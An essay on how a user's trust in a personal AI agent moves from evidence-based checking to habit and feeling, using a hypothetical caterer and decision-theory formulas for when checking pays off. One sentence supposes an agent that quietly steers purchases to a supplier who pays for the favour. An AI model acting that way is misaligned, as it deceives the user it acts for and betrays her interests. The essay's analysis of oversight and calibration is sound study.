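# How trust in AI agents shifts from rational assessment to feeling over repeated use

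## What trusting an AI agent means

Trust in an AI agent is a person's willingness to let a software system act for them when its mistakes could leave them worse off. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists who study trust in AI do not all define it the same way. Agents add a complication because a person may begin by checking an agent's work and, after months of use, feel that nothing needs checking. It is not obvious whether that person has learned that the agent is reliable or has stopped paying attention.

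Ruth, the hypothetical owner of a small catering business, gives an AI agent access to her email, her calendar and the card she pays suppliers with. In the first week, she reads every draft before it goes out. She catches a wrong delivery date, softens a reply to a difficult client, and opens each invoice before approving the payment. By the third month, the agent still stops for her approval, but she gives it without opening the draft, usually from her phone. As far as she knows, nothing has gone wrong.

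### Agents, and tools that only answer

A chatbot could have given Ruth limited help with the same emails. Chatbots answer questions and retrieve information but don't act for the user, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). An agent can in theory handle the whole exchange by receiving a coworker's message, working out a reply and sending it.

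There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges this and adopts a simple definition, an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Under *ASTELD* (2026), a stricter scheme for classifying agents, an agent must keep a lasting memory across interactions, make plans of several steps, use outside tools to carry them out, and be able to act without a person approving each step. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) includes the user in its definition, so that an assistant plans and acts on a user's behalf and in line with that user's expectations. For most purposes, an AI agent can be defined by what these accounts share, as an AI system that takes actions through tools with some independence from its user.

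"Some independence" can refer to an agent's range of actions or to its autonomy. The agent's tools determine its range of actions. In an example from *How are AI agents used?* (2026), ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user switches on a tool that gives it access. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. An agent can have a narrow range of actions and a lot of autonomy if, for example, it can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching. An agent with many tools has little autonomy if it consults its user at every turn. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend that developers choose the level of autonomy deliberately, instead of letting it rise with the agent's abilities.

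The framework sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and, at the top, observer. Ruth's case fits this scale awkwardly. The product's design still makes her an approver in the third month, as it did in the first, but in practice she has become something closer to an observer, and not a very attentive one. Her case shows that the framework describes what a design requires of the user, not how much of that the user actually does.

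Trust matters more with an agent than with a chatbot. A chatbot's draft has no effect until a user copies it into an email and sends it, and the user will probably glance at it while doing so. An agent can send the email itself after one tap. Some of the agent's actions can't be undone, and Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example.

### The personal agents of 2026

Ruth's arrangement would have been unusual a few years ago, but by late 2026 it is a consumer product. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September, and within a month and a half more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents". Dots were first available to subscribers paying $100 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight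 with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened them to those paying $20 on 2 December.

These products do roughly what Ruth's agent does. Muse can use accounts such as Gmail and a calendar once the user gives permission. A Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and keeps working after the user closes the chat. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a Dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar, offers two delivery options with prices, and waits for approval before placing the order. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) adds that American subscribers on the cheaper plan can now complete purchases inside ChatGPT, again with their approval.

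Both companies rely on user approval as a safeguard. Meta promises that Muse will always ask before it buys anything or sends an email, and users can restrict it to read-only access. Dots users can write rules that require approval for particular actions or block them altogether. *Meta rolls out consumer AI agent in Singapore* (Koh, 2026) reports that Meta also warns people at registration that Muse may make mistakes and urges them to review its work. These safeguards ensure that Ruth gets a request for approval on her phone, but it is up to her to read what she is approving.

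Unlike earlier software, these agents are sold as something to keep, and this matters for trust. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises assistants that take on "ongoing responsibilities" and learn what matters to the user. Keverenge notes that each Dot appears as a colourful, fuzzy character that the user can name. Someone who asks a chatbot one question has little history with it, but Ruth has used her agent for three months, long enough for her reasons for trusting it to change without her deciding that they should.

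### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Psychologists most often define trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) quotes that definition and shows how researchers have adapted it to machines. For an AI agent, trust is an attitude of willingness to rely on it when its failure could harm the user. In tests by Koh's newspaper, Muse watched the weather forecast and sent umbrella reminders, which requires little trust because a missed reminder does little harm. Letting an agent pay suppliers requires more, because a mistake could lose money.

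Ruth relies on the agent whenever she acts as if it will do the task properly, whatever she thinks or feels about it. She limits her reliance by checking, which means inspecting an action, plan or result before accepting it. Someone can rely on an agent without trusting it. Suppose Ruth's brother works for a firm that handles expense claims through an agent. He thinks the agent is careless, but he has forty receipts and a deadline, so he submits whatever it produces.

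Some evidence suggests that real people behave like the brother. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet shifted their judgements about as much on advice from either. The review also covers the opposite mismatch, documented more often, in which people say they trust a system but then don't use it. A tally of Ruth's unread approvals therefore measures her reliance and is only weak evidence of her trust. Asking her in a survey whether she trusts the agent would be a similarly weak guide to what she does at eleven at night with nine approvals waiting.

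Some philosophers object to speaking of trust in AI at all. They argue that trust between people depends on the other party's good will or sense of obligation, and that an AI system has neither. In their view, people can rely on an AI system as they rely on a chair, but calling this trust is a mistake, possibly a dangerous one. Everett and colleagues reply that people may treat AI systems as things to be trusted whether or not the philosophers are right. They cite a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This reply seems sufficient for defining terms, since trust as defined above is Ruth's attitude and does not depend on the agent's inner life. But it does not fully answer the objection. If the philosophers were right and Ruth came to trust the agent because she believed it cared about her business, she would be wrong about what kind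 of thing it is, and might also be wrong about how often it errs.

Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, and means that the agent deserves to be trusted. Everett and colleagues distinguish actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness, and either can exist without the other. In Koh's account of the Muse tests, the agent reserved a restaurant table without difficulty but failed to cancel the booking because it tried to log in to an account that did not exist. One failure is not enough to establish a failure rate. But if the fault is a lasting one, a user who had watched the agent make a dozen reservations and never asked it to cancel one would trust it with a cancellation even though it did not deserve that trust.

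Trustworthiness also covers more than getting tasks done. Everett and colleagues point out that an AI system can be capable but deceptive, or reliable but unethical. Ruth would have reason to distrust her agent if it always placed her orders correctly but steered them towards a supplier who paid for the favour.

### Calibration and rational grounding

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an agent and how reliable it is. Say the agent handles 98 emails in every 100 properly. If Ruth expects about two bad ones in a hundred, her trust is well calibrated. If she expects none she trusts it too much, and if she expects twenty, too little. The match can be good for one task and poor for another, so she might be right about the agent's emails and badly wrong about its payments. (How much she should check is a further question, since it depends on what a bad email costs her.)

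Trust is well calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is, regardless of how the person came to trust it. Ruth's neighbour installs the same agent because he likes the look of the character on the screen, and from the first morning he approves everything without reading it. He expects it to get nearly everything right and is correct by luck, so his trust is as well calibrated as Ruth's could be.

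The neighbour's trust lacks rational grounding. Trust is rationally grounded to the extent that a person's evidence supports it and that it would change if the evidence changed. The neighbour fails the first condition because he has no evidence. He would also fail the second if he kept approving everything with the same confidence after someone swapped in a much worse agent behind the same friendly character and told him about its mistakes. That would show that his trust never depended on the agent's performance. Ruth has some rational grounding after one week, and would have a good deal more after reading three hundred drafts.

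Grounded trust can also be wrong. Ruth might read three hundred sound drafts from an agent whose rare errors all happen to come later, or the agent might change after she has read them. Forlini reports that in November OpenAI began routing Dots' tasks to various models that use less computing power than its top model, and that newer models arrived within weeks. OpenAI says, perhaps rightly, that the newer models do better on demanding tasks. But a different model may have written the December drafts, so someone who read every draft in October has evidence that is out of date to some unknown extent, and they are not collecting any more if they have stopped reading.

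### What has changed for Ruth

Ruth has stopped reading. At least four things could have caused this change, and they differ in what they imply about the basis of her trust.

She may have quit reading the drafts because she learned that the agent is good. In the first week she had no record to go on, so she read everything. Since then she has seen many drafts, and the errors became rare and then stopped. If so, her trust is better grounded in the third month than in the first, and it is reasonable for her to check less. This is rational trust, which rests on a judgement of the agent's competence and reliability. Anthropic makes a related argument that oversight requires a person to be in a position to intervene when it matters, not to approve every action.

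Or she may be tired and have a kitchen to run. Her opinion of the agent has not changed since the first week, and if asked, she would say that she ought to be reading these. She relies on the agent more but doesn't trust it more, so her trust is as well grounded as it was before. She is taking a risk she does not endorse, like her brother with his receipts.

Habit would look much the same from outside. Ruth has seen the approval request so often without consequence that she now taps to approve it without thinking. Psychologists call this weakening of response habituation. It need not involve any view about the agent. Ruth might have a reasonable opinion of its reliability, which she would revise as soon as she heard of a mistake, and still approve an email that contains one.

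Or she may have come to feel safe with it. This is feeling-based trust, which rests on felt security, closeness or a sense of being cared for. Under these definitions, feeling-based trust can still be rationally grounded, though some of the research that Everett and colleagues describe treats emotional trust as the more irrational kind. Her sense that nothing needs checking follows the evidence if it comes from three hundred good drafts and vanishes after one bad payment. Her trust loses its rational grounding only if the feeling keeps it in place when the evidence no longer would.

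The approval log looks the same in each of these cases. Anthropic has a similar problem with its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default requires users to approve each action by hand. Users may approve fewer actions by hand because they trust the agent more, but Anthropic notes that some may only be adjusting the settings to suit themselves. Ruth's response to bad news would distinguish the explanations. Suppose a friend tells her that the same agent paid an invoice twice. If her trust was based on evidence, she starts reading payments again. If she is tired, she agrees that she should but puts it off. If she approves out of habit, she means to read them but finds she has already tapped. If her feeling of trust no longer depends on the evidence, she sees no reason to look.

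More than one of these could be true of her at once, and the mix could change from month to month. So the question has two parts. As a person keeps using an agent, does their trust come to depend less on evidence they have and would act on? Where it does, has a feeling of security replaced that evidence as the basis for their trust?

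## Trust as a judgement from evidence

If Ruth stopped reading because she learned that the agent is good, her trust rests on an estimate. She thinks the agent will very probably handle the next email properly, so she doesn't read it. A long tradition in economics and sociology treats trust in general as this kind of estimate. This approach gives a fairly exact answer to how much evidence Ruth needs before she can reasonably stop reading.

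### Trust as a bet

Furlong's *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought* quotes an influential 1988 definition by the sociologist Diego Gambetta. For Gambetta, trust is "a particular level of a subjective probability" that another party will perform some action, judged before one can monitor the action. The probability is subjective because it is the truster's own degree of belief, which may be mistaken. When we call someone trustworthy, we mean the probability is high enough for us to consider cooperating with them.

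How likely someone must be to prove trustworthy before we should trust them depends on the stakes. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman compares trust to a bet, which a person should make when the odds that the other party will prove trustworthy are greater than the possible loss divided by the possible gain. In his main example, a Norwegian shipowner telephones a London merchant bank and asks for £200,000 within half an hour, because a shipyard in Amsterdam won't release his ship without it. The bank's manager arranges the money in minutes, with no contract. The manager described such decisions as "a simple mathematical equation with one unknown quantity". Coleman gives no figure for the bank's possible gain, but if the manager expected £10,000 from future business, he would need the odds of repayment to be better than 20 to 1, a probability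 of just over 95%.

Ruth faces the same unknown quantity and can estimate it only from what she has seen or heard. In *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, Hardin (1992) argues that rational people must choose based on what they know, so an account of trust should start from that knowledge rather than the objective risk. An engineer with access to a million of the agent's logs and a caterer with three months of emails could reasonably trust it to different degrees.

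In a passage quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, Hardin later proposed a more specific reason for thinking someone trustworthy, which is that they value their relationship with you and so have their own interest in looking after your interests. This is hard to apply to an AI agent, which has no obvious stake in keeping Ruth as a customer. The company that sells the agent does have a stake, so she has some reason to expect it to fix faults that annoy many subscribers, but less reason to expect it to fix those that few people ever notice.

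### Records and stated confidence

The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo, in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, built a version of this account for software agents that must decide whether to trust one another. Taddeo thought software was the easier case because designers set its criteria for deciding and it has no feelings to complicate them. Each agent calculates another's success rate at a similar goal and trusts it only if that rate is above a threshold. The threshold can't be so low that the agent would do better to perform the task itself. Agents don't trust one that has no record, although they may still deal with it.

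The record can come from other people's dealings. Taddeo compares it to a chronicle that any agent in the system can consult, and gives the example of a service that pools users' ratings of websites. Ruth could in principle rely on other caterers' experience in the same way, as long as they had actually checked the agent's work.

In Taddeo's model, trust lets an agent delegate a task without supervising it, which saves time and energy. Taddeo proposes measuring trust by this saving, as (1 − 2x)³, where x is the share of its resources that an agent spends on supervising or replacing another. The result is 1 when the agent spends nothing, 0 when it spends half, and −1 when it spends everything. This could work for software that supervises less only when the record warrants it. It would be a poor measure for Ruth, because on a night when she was too tired to open anything, she would get the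 maximum trust score of 1.

*A Metacognitive Approach to Trust and a Case Study* (Muntean, 2019) offers a Bayesian version, in which the truster starts with a degree of belief in the agent and updates it as the agent acts. In the simplest form, trust is rational when the probability that the agent has represented the world correctly reaches a threshold. Muntean then adds a second process inside the agent that estimates, as the agent makes decisions, how likely they are to be right. The agent's confidence becomes part of the evidence, but it supports trust only if using it improves accuracy.

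Suppose Ruth's agent writes 1,000 emails, of which 20 are bad, and marks 50 as ones it is unsure about. If 15 of the bad emails are among those 50, only 5 are left in the other 950, or 1 in 190. Ruth can then read the marked emails and has much better reason to skip the rest than she would without the marks. If the agent had marked 50 at random, about one bad email would be among them and the marks would be worthless. She can't tell from how confident the agent sounds whether its marks are useful, so she has to read some of the unmarked emails as well.

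Muntean's formal condition seems slightly off. It requires that a correct result be at least as probable with the confidence estimate as without it. But when an agent is rightly unsure about a draft, its doubt should lower Ruth's estimate that the draft is correct, and the signal is most useful to her in these cases. The condition makes more sense if it applies to the agent's work overall. Muntean seems to intend this, since a rational agent in the same paper answers "unable to classify" instead of guessing when its confidence is low.

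### When a check is worth its cost

Coleman's bettor can only take the bet or walk away, but Ruth can also let the agent prepare a payment and check it before it goes out. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, adds a similar option to Coleman's model. An employer who does not trust a worker can pay to monitor the work, which detects shirking with a probability below one. Monitoring also makes workers more likely to do the job, since they lose their pay if caught shirking. The rule below leaves out this deterrent effect and counts only the failures that a check catches.

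Let *p* be the probability that an action is faulty, *L* the loss if a faulty action goes through, *d* the chance that a check catches the fault, and *c* the cost of the check. If Ruth approves without looking, her expected loss is *p* × *L*. If she checks, she pays *c* for certain and still suffers the loss when the action is faulty and the check misses it, which comes to *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is therefore the cheaper choice when

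*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a faulty payment to a supplier would cost Ruth $5,000, her check catches four faults in five, and the three minutes it takes are worth $2. Then *d* × *L* is $4,000, and she should check whenever the probability of a fault is above 2 in 4,000, or 1 in 2,000. For a routine email in which a mistake would cost $50, *d* × *L* is $40, so the threshold is 5%.

Ruth can choose how closely to check, though the rule assumes a single kind of check with a fixed cost. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), light verification catches obvious errors with little effort, and each further step, such as redoing a calculation or consulting an expert, takes more. If a ten-cent glance at the payee and the total caught one fault in ten, it would be worth its cost on a $5,000 payment until the fault probability fell to 1 in 5,000. So when a careful check is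 no longer worth its cost, Ruth should still take a glance. The model also includes the cost to the worker of redoing a task after finding an error. If fixing a bad email costs Ruth $10, catching it saves her $40 instead of $50, so the threshold for checking emails rises from 5% to 6.25%, while the threshold for payments barely changes.

She could also make the payment herself. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that, for agents deciding whether to act on stored information, verification is worthwhile only within a certain range of stakes. Suppose that making a payment by hand costs Ruth $20 of her time, that half the payments that fail her check are faulty, and that 1 in 1,000 of those that pass are faulty too. If a fault would cost less than $40, she should let the payment through even if it fails the check. If a fault would cost more than $20,000, she should make the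 payment by hand even if it passes. In either case the check can't change what she should do, so she shouldn't pay for it.

### How many clean runs are enough

All of this depends on the failure rate *p*, which Ruth doesn't know. A standard way to estimate it is to start by treating every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior) and update after each run. After *n* runs without a fault, the expected failure rate is 1/(*n* + 2). Before any runs, this estimate is one half, which is more pessimistic than most people would be about a product they had just bought, but it falls quickly with fault-free runs.

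After 300 clean runs, the estimate is 1 in 302, or 0.33%. This is far below the threshold for the $50 emails, which Ruth could have stopped checking after 18. For the $5,000 payments, it is more than six times the threshold. Checking the next payment costs $2 and would save her an expected $13, so she should keep checking them until she has seen about 2,000. The table assumes 25 actions of each kind a week and the same $2 check.

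| Loss from a fault | Check while the fault probability exceeds | Clean runs needed before stopping | Time at 25 a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | 1 in 20 | 18 | under a week |
| $500 | 1 in 200 | 198 | 8 weeks |
| $5,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1,998 | about a year and a half |
| $100,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 39,998 | about 31 years |

The starting assumption matters less for the larger sums. If Ruth had begun by expecting one fault in 100, perhaps from reading reviews, that would be like having seen 98 clean runs. She would need no runs of her own before leaving the $50 emails unread, but she would still need 1,900 for the $5,000 payments.

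The formula assumes that Ruth would have noticed any fault, but her check misses one in five, so a run that looked clean may have contained a fault. Allowing for this raises the requirement for the payments from about 2,000 runs to about 2,500. If Ruth found a single fault, the estimate would double to 2/(*n* + 2), and she would need about 4,000 runs, even before allowing for faults that her check had missed.

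The rule also leaves out the benefit of what Ruth learns by checking. Reading a payment today helps her decide whether to read the next hundred. Coleman observes that people look for information to move their estimate well away from the point where they would be indifferent between trusting and not trusting. A new user might therefore sensibly read more payments than the rule requires.

Testing a partner before relying on it can cost more than it saves. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave language models 74 scenarios in which they had to decide whether to run such a test, and in 32 of them the best choice was not to. In one scenario, an archive team could pay 0.30 to test a junior source, but the test would reduce the team's expected later losses by only 0.046. Six of the seven models paid for it. One of the six saw the source pass and then made the best choices, so anyone who judged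 that model by the outcome would have missed its mistake in paying for the test.

Falling scrutiny can therefore be rational. A user who reads everything in the first week and almost no routine emails by the third month may be doing what the evidence supports. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly treats skimming an agent's code changes as a cost-benefit decision for programmers, and calls shallow review "the rational response" when the consequence of a missed defect feels remote. That is too generous, because a consequence can feel remote without being unlikely or small. After 300 clean payments, a $5,000 mistake probably feels very remote to Ruth, but she still has 1,700 payments to go.

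### How the grounds decay

In these calculations, *n* is the number of runs that Ruth has checked, so it stops growing when she stops checking. If she checks 300 payments and then approves another 3,000 without opening them, it will seem to her that the agent has got 3,300 right, but she has checked only 300. The other 3,000 support her estimate only to the extent that she would have heard about any faults. A supplier who doesn't get paid will telephone, but one who gets paid twice may not. If she would hear about one fault in ten without checking, 3,000 unchecked payments with no reported faults give her about as much evidence as 300 that she had checked.

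Taddeo's model leaves a gap when applied to people, because it requires a record of how each task turned out but defines trust partly as not supervising. Someone else has to keep the record, and Ruth has nobody to do it. She can't rely on other caterers' records if they have all stopped reading too. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm the steps of a long task, reaches a related conclusion: as agents make fewer errors, the value of checking lies less in catching errors and more in keeping the user's trust calibrated.

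Distrust can outlast the evidence for it in the same way. Hardin notes that bad experience may lower trust and so reduce opportunities for mutual gain. A caterer who gave up on an agent after one botched order won't find out that the next version handles orders well.

Even a long record of careful checks is evidence only about the agent as it was. Suppose Ruth has read 2,000 clean payments, which puts her at the threshold, and the company then changes the underlying model, as OpenAI did with Dots in November. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the new version gets 1 in 50 payments wrong, and otherwise expects it to be as good as the old one. Her estimate of the chance of an error should rise to about 1 in 400, which is five times the threshold and roughly what it would have been after 400 clean runs. The update might also improve the agent, but that would save her very little because she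 was about to stop reading anyway, while a decline could cost her thousands.

The same difficulty arises when the agent stays the same but the kind of task is new. For Taddeo, trustworthiness always concerns a specific kind of goal, so an agent that is trustworthy for collecting data about someone's purchases may not be trustworthy for protecting that person's privacy. Ruth's 300 emails to clients are some evidence about the agent's emails to suppliers, weaker evidence about its payments, and perhaps no evidence about how it would negotiate a lease. The formula does not account for differences between tasks, and would give 1/302 even for the lease if someone entered 300, so how far the evidence carries over is a matter of judgement.

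Rare, severe failures are the hardest to learn about. If an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 runs, there is a 74% chance that 300 runs will contain none, and Ruth's record would look the same as that of an agent that never makes such mistakes. If the disaster would cost $100,000, for example because the agent sent everything in the business account to a fraudster, the threshold is 1 in 40,000. At 25 payments a week, she would need about 31 years of clean payments to reach it, so her own experience can't justify leaving such a risk unchecked. *When Should Users Check?* suggests exploring mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, which would apply however accurate the system seemed.

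Any of this can happen without changing Ruth's experience. She sees the same character on the screen and the same request for approval, and her estimate has not changed since the day she stopped reading.

### Whether anyone calculates like this

One objection is that nobody makes these calculations. Ruth has never heard of a uniform prior, and she hasn't assigned a value to three minutes of her evening. Furlong describes a view from the wider social sciences that some calculations are too difficult for people even when they have all the information. On that view, people often trust because they follow a shared norm, as drivers do when they give way to traffic from the right, and they may not estimate a probability at all.

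One reply, which Furlong takes from the legal scholar Richard Craswell, is that we can disregard what goes on in people's heads. If they always act as a calculating person would, the calculating theory is the simplest explanation of their behaviour. This might satisfy an economist who wants to predict transactions, but it is a poor reply in Ruth's case. It assumes that people do act as if they had calculated, which is an open question when they use AI agents. It also ignores a difference between Ruth and her neighbour. Both may leave every $50 email unread, and both may be right to, but only Ruth would start reading again if she learned that the agent had changed.

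A better reply is that the account sets a standard for trust rather than describing how people think. People can fall short of a standard without refuting it. Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, takes this approach to trust between people. He asks what reasons justify it and concludes that trust should normally follow the evidence. He adds that these reasons must be ones that real people could have. A rough form of the checking rule seems to pass this test, because Ruth can apply it without the formula. She needs only some idea of what a bad payment would cost her and how many payments she has read since the agent last changed.

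Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argue that a bare probability hides the reasons behind it. In their example, a father worried about his daughter walking home with a boy from her school asks his son what the boy is like, rather than how probable an assault is. Durante, in *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, follows them in holding that a prediction from observed frequency is not enough for trust, which must rest on a view of the other party's qualities, such as competence and willingness.

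Willingness may be the wrong word for software, but the complaint is a reasonable one. Suppose Ruth's agent gets 1 payment in 300 wrong. It might be misreading handwritten invoices or accepting fake ones. The probability is the same, but she would look for different things in each case, and a fraudster could quickly make the second fault much more common. Knowing why the agent fails would also help her judge how it will do on a new task, which a count of clean runs can't do. Ruth can still estimate the probability of an error, but she has reason to base it on more than a tally.

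Taddeo's example of trust between people shows a loophole in this standard. R trusts her bank to pay her bills because she has read reviews, had a good impression of an employee and seen every bill paid so far. G picked a bank without looking and trusts it because he would rather run a high risk than think about his bills. Both leave the bank unsupervised. Under the checking rule, G could defend himself by saying that he hates checking so much that his *c* is enormous. If any reluctance counts as a cost, nobody ever fails the standard, so *c* has to be a cost that the person would stand by on reflection. When Ruth skips checking a $5,000 payment after 300 clean ones, she is acting as though three minutes of her time were worth more than $13. That may well be true on a Saturday when she has a wedding to cater, but it probably isn't on a quiet Tuesday. If she still doesn't open the invoice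 then, her estimate of the agent's reliability can't justify her decision.

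## Trust as a feeling of security

Ruth may leave the invoice unopened because she feels safe with the agent. She approves the payment without estimating the chance that it's wrong, because it doesn't occur to her that it might be. Philosophers and psychologists have studied this side of trust mostly between people, and they disagree about what it consists of. One tradition describes it as a sense that the other party means well. A newer account describes it as no longer asking whether the other party will do what you rely on them to do, which doesn't require Ruth to think that her agent could care about her.

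### Optimism about goodwill

The modern philosophical debate about trust began with a 1986 essay by Annette Baier. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* retells one of its contrasts. A teacher notices that a colleague walks past her door at five to twelve every day, and starts using this as her signal to leave for class. If the colleague stays home one day, the teacher has no grounds for complaint, but if the colleague had promised to knock and then forgot, the teacher could feel betrayed. Baier calls the first case mere reliance and the second trust, and argues that trust involves taking the other person to have goodwill towards you.

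Karen Jones developed an account of trust as a feeling. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, quotes her definition of trust as "an affective attitude of confidence about the goodwill and competence of another" within the area where the two people deal with each other. The definition also includes an expectation that the other person will be moved by the thought that you are counting on them. Because the attitude is a feeling, people may lack it despite good reasons to trust, or keep it when their reasons are poor.

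Bernd Lahno, another philosopher, also treats trust as an emotional attitude, and emphasises that these attitudes shape what a person notices and how they interpret it. An odd phrase in one of the agent's drafts that looks like a mistake to Ruth in the first week might look like a nice touch by the third month. If Lahno is right, a trusting person can keep checking but learn less from it. Ruth's check of a payment was supposed to catch four faults in five. If feeling safe cut this to two in five, 300 payments that looked clean to her would give her only about as much evidence as 120 perfect checks, instead of 240.

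Psychologists usually trace the distinction between two kinds of trust to Daniel McAllister's 1995 study of colleagues at work. McAllister separated trust based on a colleague's competence and reliability from affect-based trust, which grows out of mutual care and concern. Research on working relationships has found that affect-based trust holds up better against short-term problems and errors, according to *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024). This resilience can be sensible between colleagues, since someone who cares about you will probably try to fix a mistake. It is harder to justify with an AI agent, unless the company behind it would fix the mistake.

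### Trust as no longer asking

Nguyen accepts that people trust each other in the ways that Baier and Jones describe, but argues that another form of trust can be directed at objects. To trust something in this sense is to have "an attitude of not questioning" that it will do its job. This attitude has two layers: a disposition to accept immediately that the thing will work, and a disposition to deflect questions about whether to accept this.

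Walking shows the difference between this attitude and reliance. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground, because there is nothing else to stand on, but tests it before each step. On a pavement, the same person walks without thinking about the ground. Nguyen's most persuasive example is a crash in which another driver swerved across a country road and hit Nguyen's car head-on. Afterwards, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and was no less optimistic about their goodwill, but could no longer stop worrying about them. Since Nguyen's estimate of other drivers had not changed either, the crash must have taken away something else.

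A beginning climber may know that modern ropes don't break in normal use, and may have chosen a careful partner to hold the rope, but still be unable to stop thinking about the danger. An experienced climber gives the rope no thought and concentrates on the climb. Nguyen calls this state an attitude, and it may not feel like anything in particular. It is close to a feeling of security, which people often notice only when they lose it.

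Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because their attention is limited. A sensible person who has decided where to eat tonight doesn't reconsider every time their appetite shifts slightly. Trust similarly lets us stop questioning things outside us. Nguyen's household keeps a shared shopping list online, and whichever spouse is at the shop buys what is on it without wondering who added the eggs. An agent would save Ruth very little time if she had to reconsider each of its actions.

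Unquestioning trust can begin with good evidence. Nguyen separates what trust is from how a person came to have it, so a climber can decide to stop questioning a rope because it has held many times. But rational grounding also requires that trust would change if the evidence changed, and unquestioning trust persists despite some considerations that would normally count against relying on something. Only significantly stronger reasons defeat it. If Ruth's agent paid a supplier twice, that would probably be enough. A notice that the company had updated the model might not be, although it could be a good reason to start reading payments again. People who trust in this way therefore tend to disregard mild, impersonal warnings, which may be the only kind a software change produces.

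Nguyen acknowledges this danger. A search engine can change without its users knowing, and the change then affects the thinking of anyone who has stopped questioning it. Nguyen compares this unquestioning attitude to an open border between two countries, where the lack of checks is both efficient and risky.

### Familiarity, habit, liking and attachment

Familiarity means knowing what to expect, which need not be reassuring. If Ruth's agent regularly misspelled the names of Welsh farms, she would be familiar with the fault and would check for it. Immanuel Kant is a harder case. His daily walk was supposedly so punctual that the people of Königsberg could tell the time by it, and philosophers since Baier have used the story as an example of relying on someone without trusting them. In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) points out that on accounts like Nguyen's, the townspeople did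 trust Kant if they relied on him without thinking about it. One way to tell familiarity from trust is to imagine a merchant with a coach to catch who hears that Kant has a cold. If he checks the church clock, he was only familiar with the routine, but if he still relies on Kant's walk for the time, he had something more like trust.

Habit can also stop a person from thinking about what they rely on. Nguyen calls one such state non-trust. A hiker on an ordinary path may walk for a while without considering each step, but starts paying attention as soon as the path gets bumpy. Someone who trusts the path is disposed to resist questioning it, but this hiker is not.

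Habit and trust are hard to separate in a training method for climbers. Arno Ilgner, whose work Nguyen describes, has climbers go slightly above their last anchor and jump off repeatedly until they are bored. The repetition may simply dull their alarm, as it dulls people's response to a recurring prompt, but each fall also tests the rope. After 500 falls, a bored climber has seen the rope hold 500 times. Ruth can approve 500 payments without finding out whether any of them was right, so her boredom might feel just like the climber's but be based on much less evidence.

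Liking an agent means finding it pleasant to deal with, which is different from feeling safe with it. Ruth's neighbour likes his agent's friendly character and approves everything it does, but he might just be careless about small sums. If he hesitated when the agent asked for access to his savings, that would suggest that its friendliness had not made him feel safe. People can also feel safe with someone they don't particularly like. Nguyen cites Onora O'Neill's example of a patient who trusts a doctor for their professionalism without expecting any goodwill.

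Attachment is a bond that would make losing the other party painful. Ryan gives the example of someone who trusts a partner to be faithful despite an earlier affair, with a lot to lose and little confidence. This person doesn't feel secure but may be willing to rely on the partner because they are close. Their trust is still based on feeling, which can include closeness as well as security. A questionnaire that asked only about feeling safe would miss it. If Ruth would be sorry to lose her agent but still opens every invoice, she is attached to it without trusting it with her payments.

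### Whether asking "why" supplies the grounds

*Techno-trust and rational trust in technology* (Saariluoma, Karvonen and Rousi, 2019), a conceptual analysis that reports no experiment, treats trust as an emotional state that also involves thinking. When trust is only a feeling, people trust something because they feel good about it, as many smokers do with cigarettes. According to the paper, their trust becomes grounded, or rational, once they ask and answer why they trust it. For example, a friend's question about why a user trusts an AI agent could prompt this change.

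Asking this question may not help, because people are good at answering it. Everett and colleagues review evidence that people often behave less like scientists looking for the truth than like lawyers defending what they already believe, and that they pay more attention to information that supports their side. Ruth might tell her friend that the agent hasn't made a mistake in weeks. That is true as far as she knows, but she hasn't read its work in weeks, so her trust is no better grounded than it was before she answered.

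Parts of the Jyväskylä paper are open to this objection. It describes people with rational trust as seeking evidence "confirming the justification of their trust", but someone who looks only for confirmation will usually find some. It also states that trust becomes more rational as a person collects more data about the technology. A user who collected thirty enthusiastic reviews and ignored the complaints would have more data, but their trust would not be more rational.

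Elsewhere the paper sets a stricter standard, that people should test their feelings against empirical observations and use information beyond what the company selling the technology provides. Ruth's answer would not meet that standard. The stricter claim is plausible because it requires testing. Asking "why" helps only if it leads someone to look for evidence that could undermine their trust, and to accept it if they find it.

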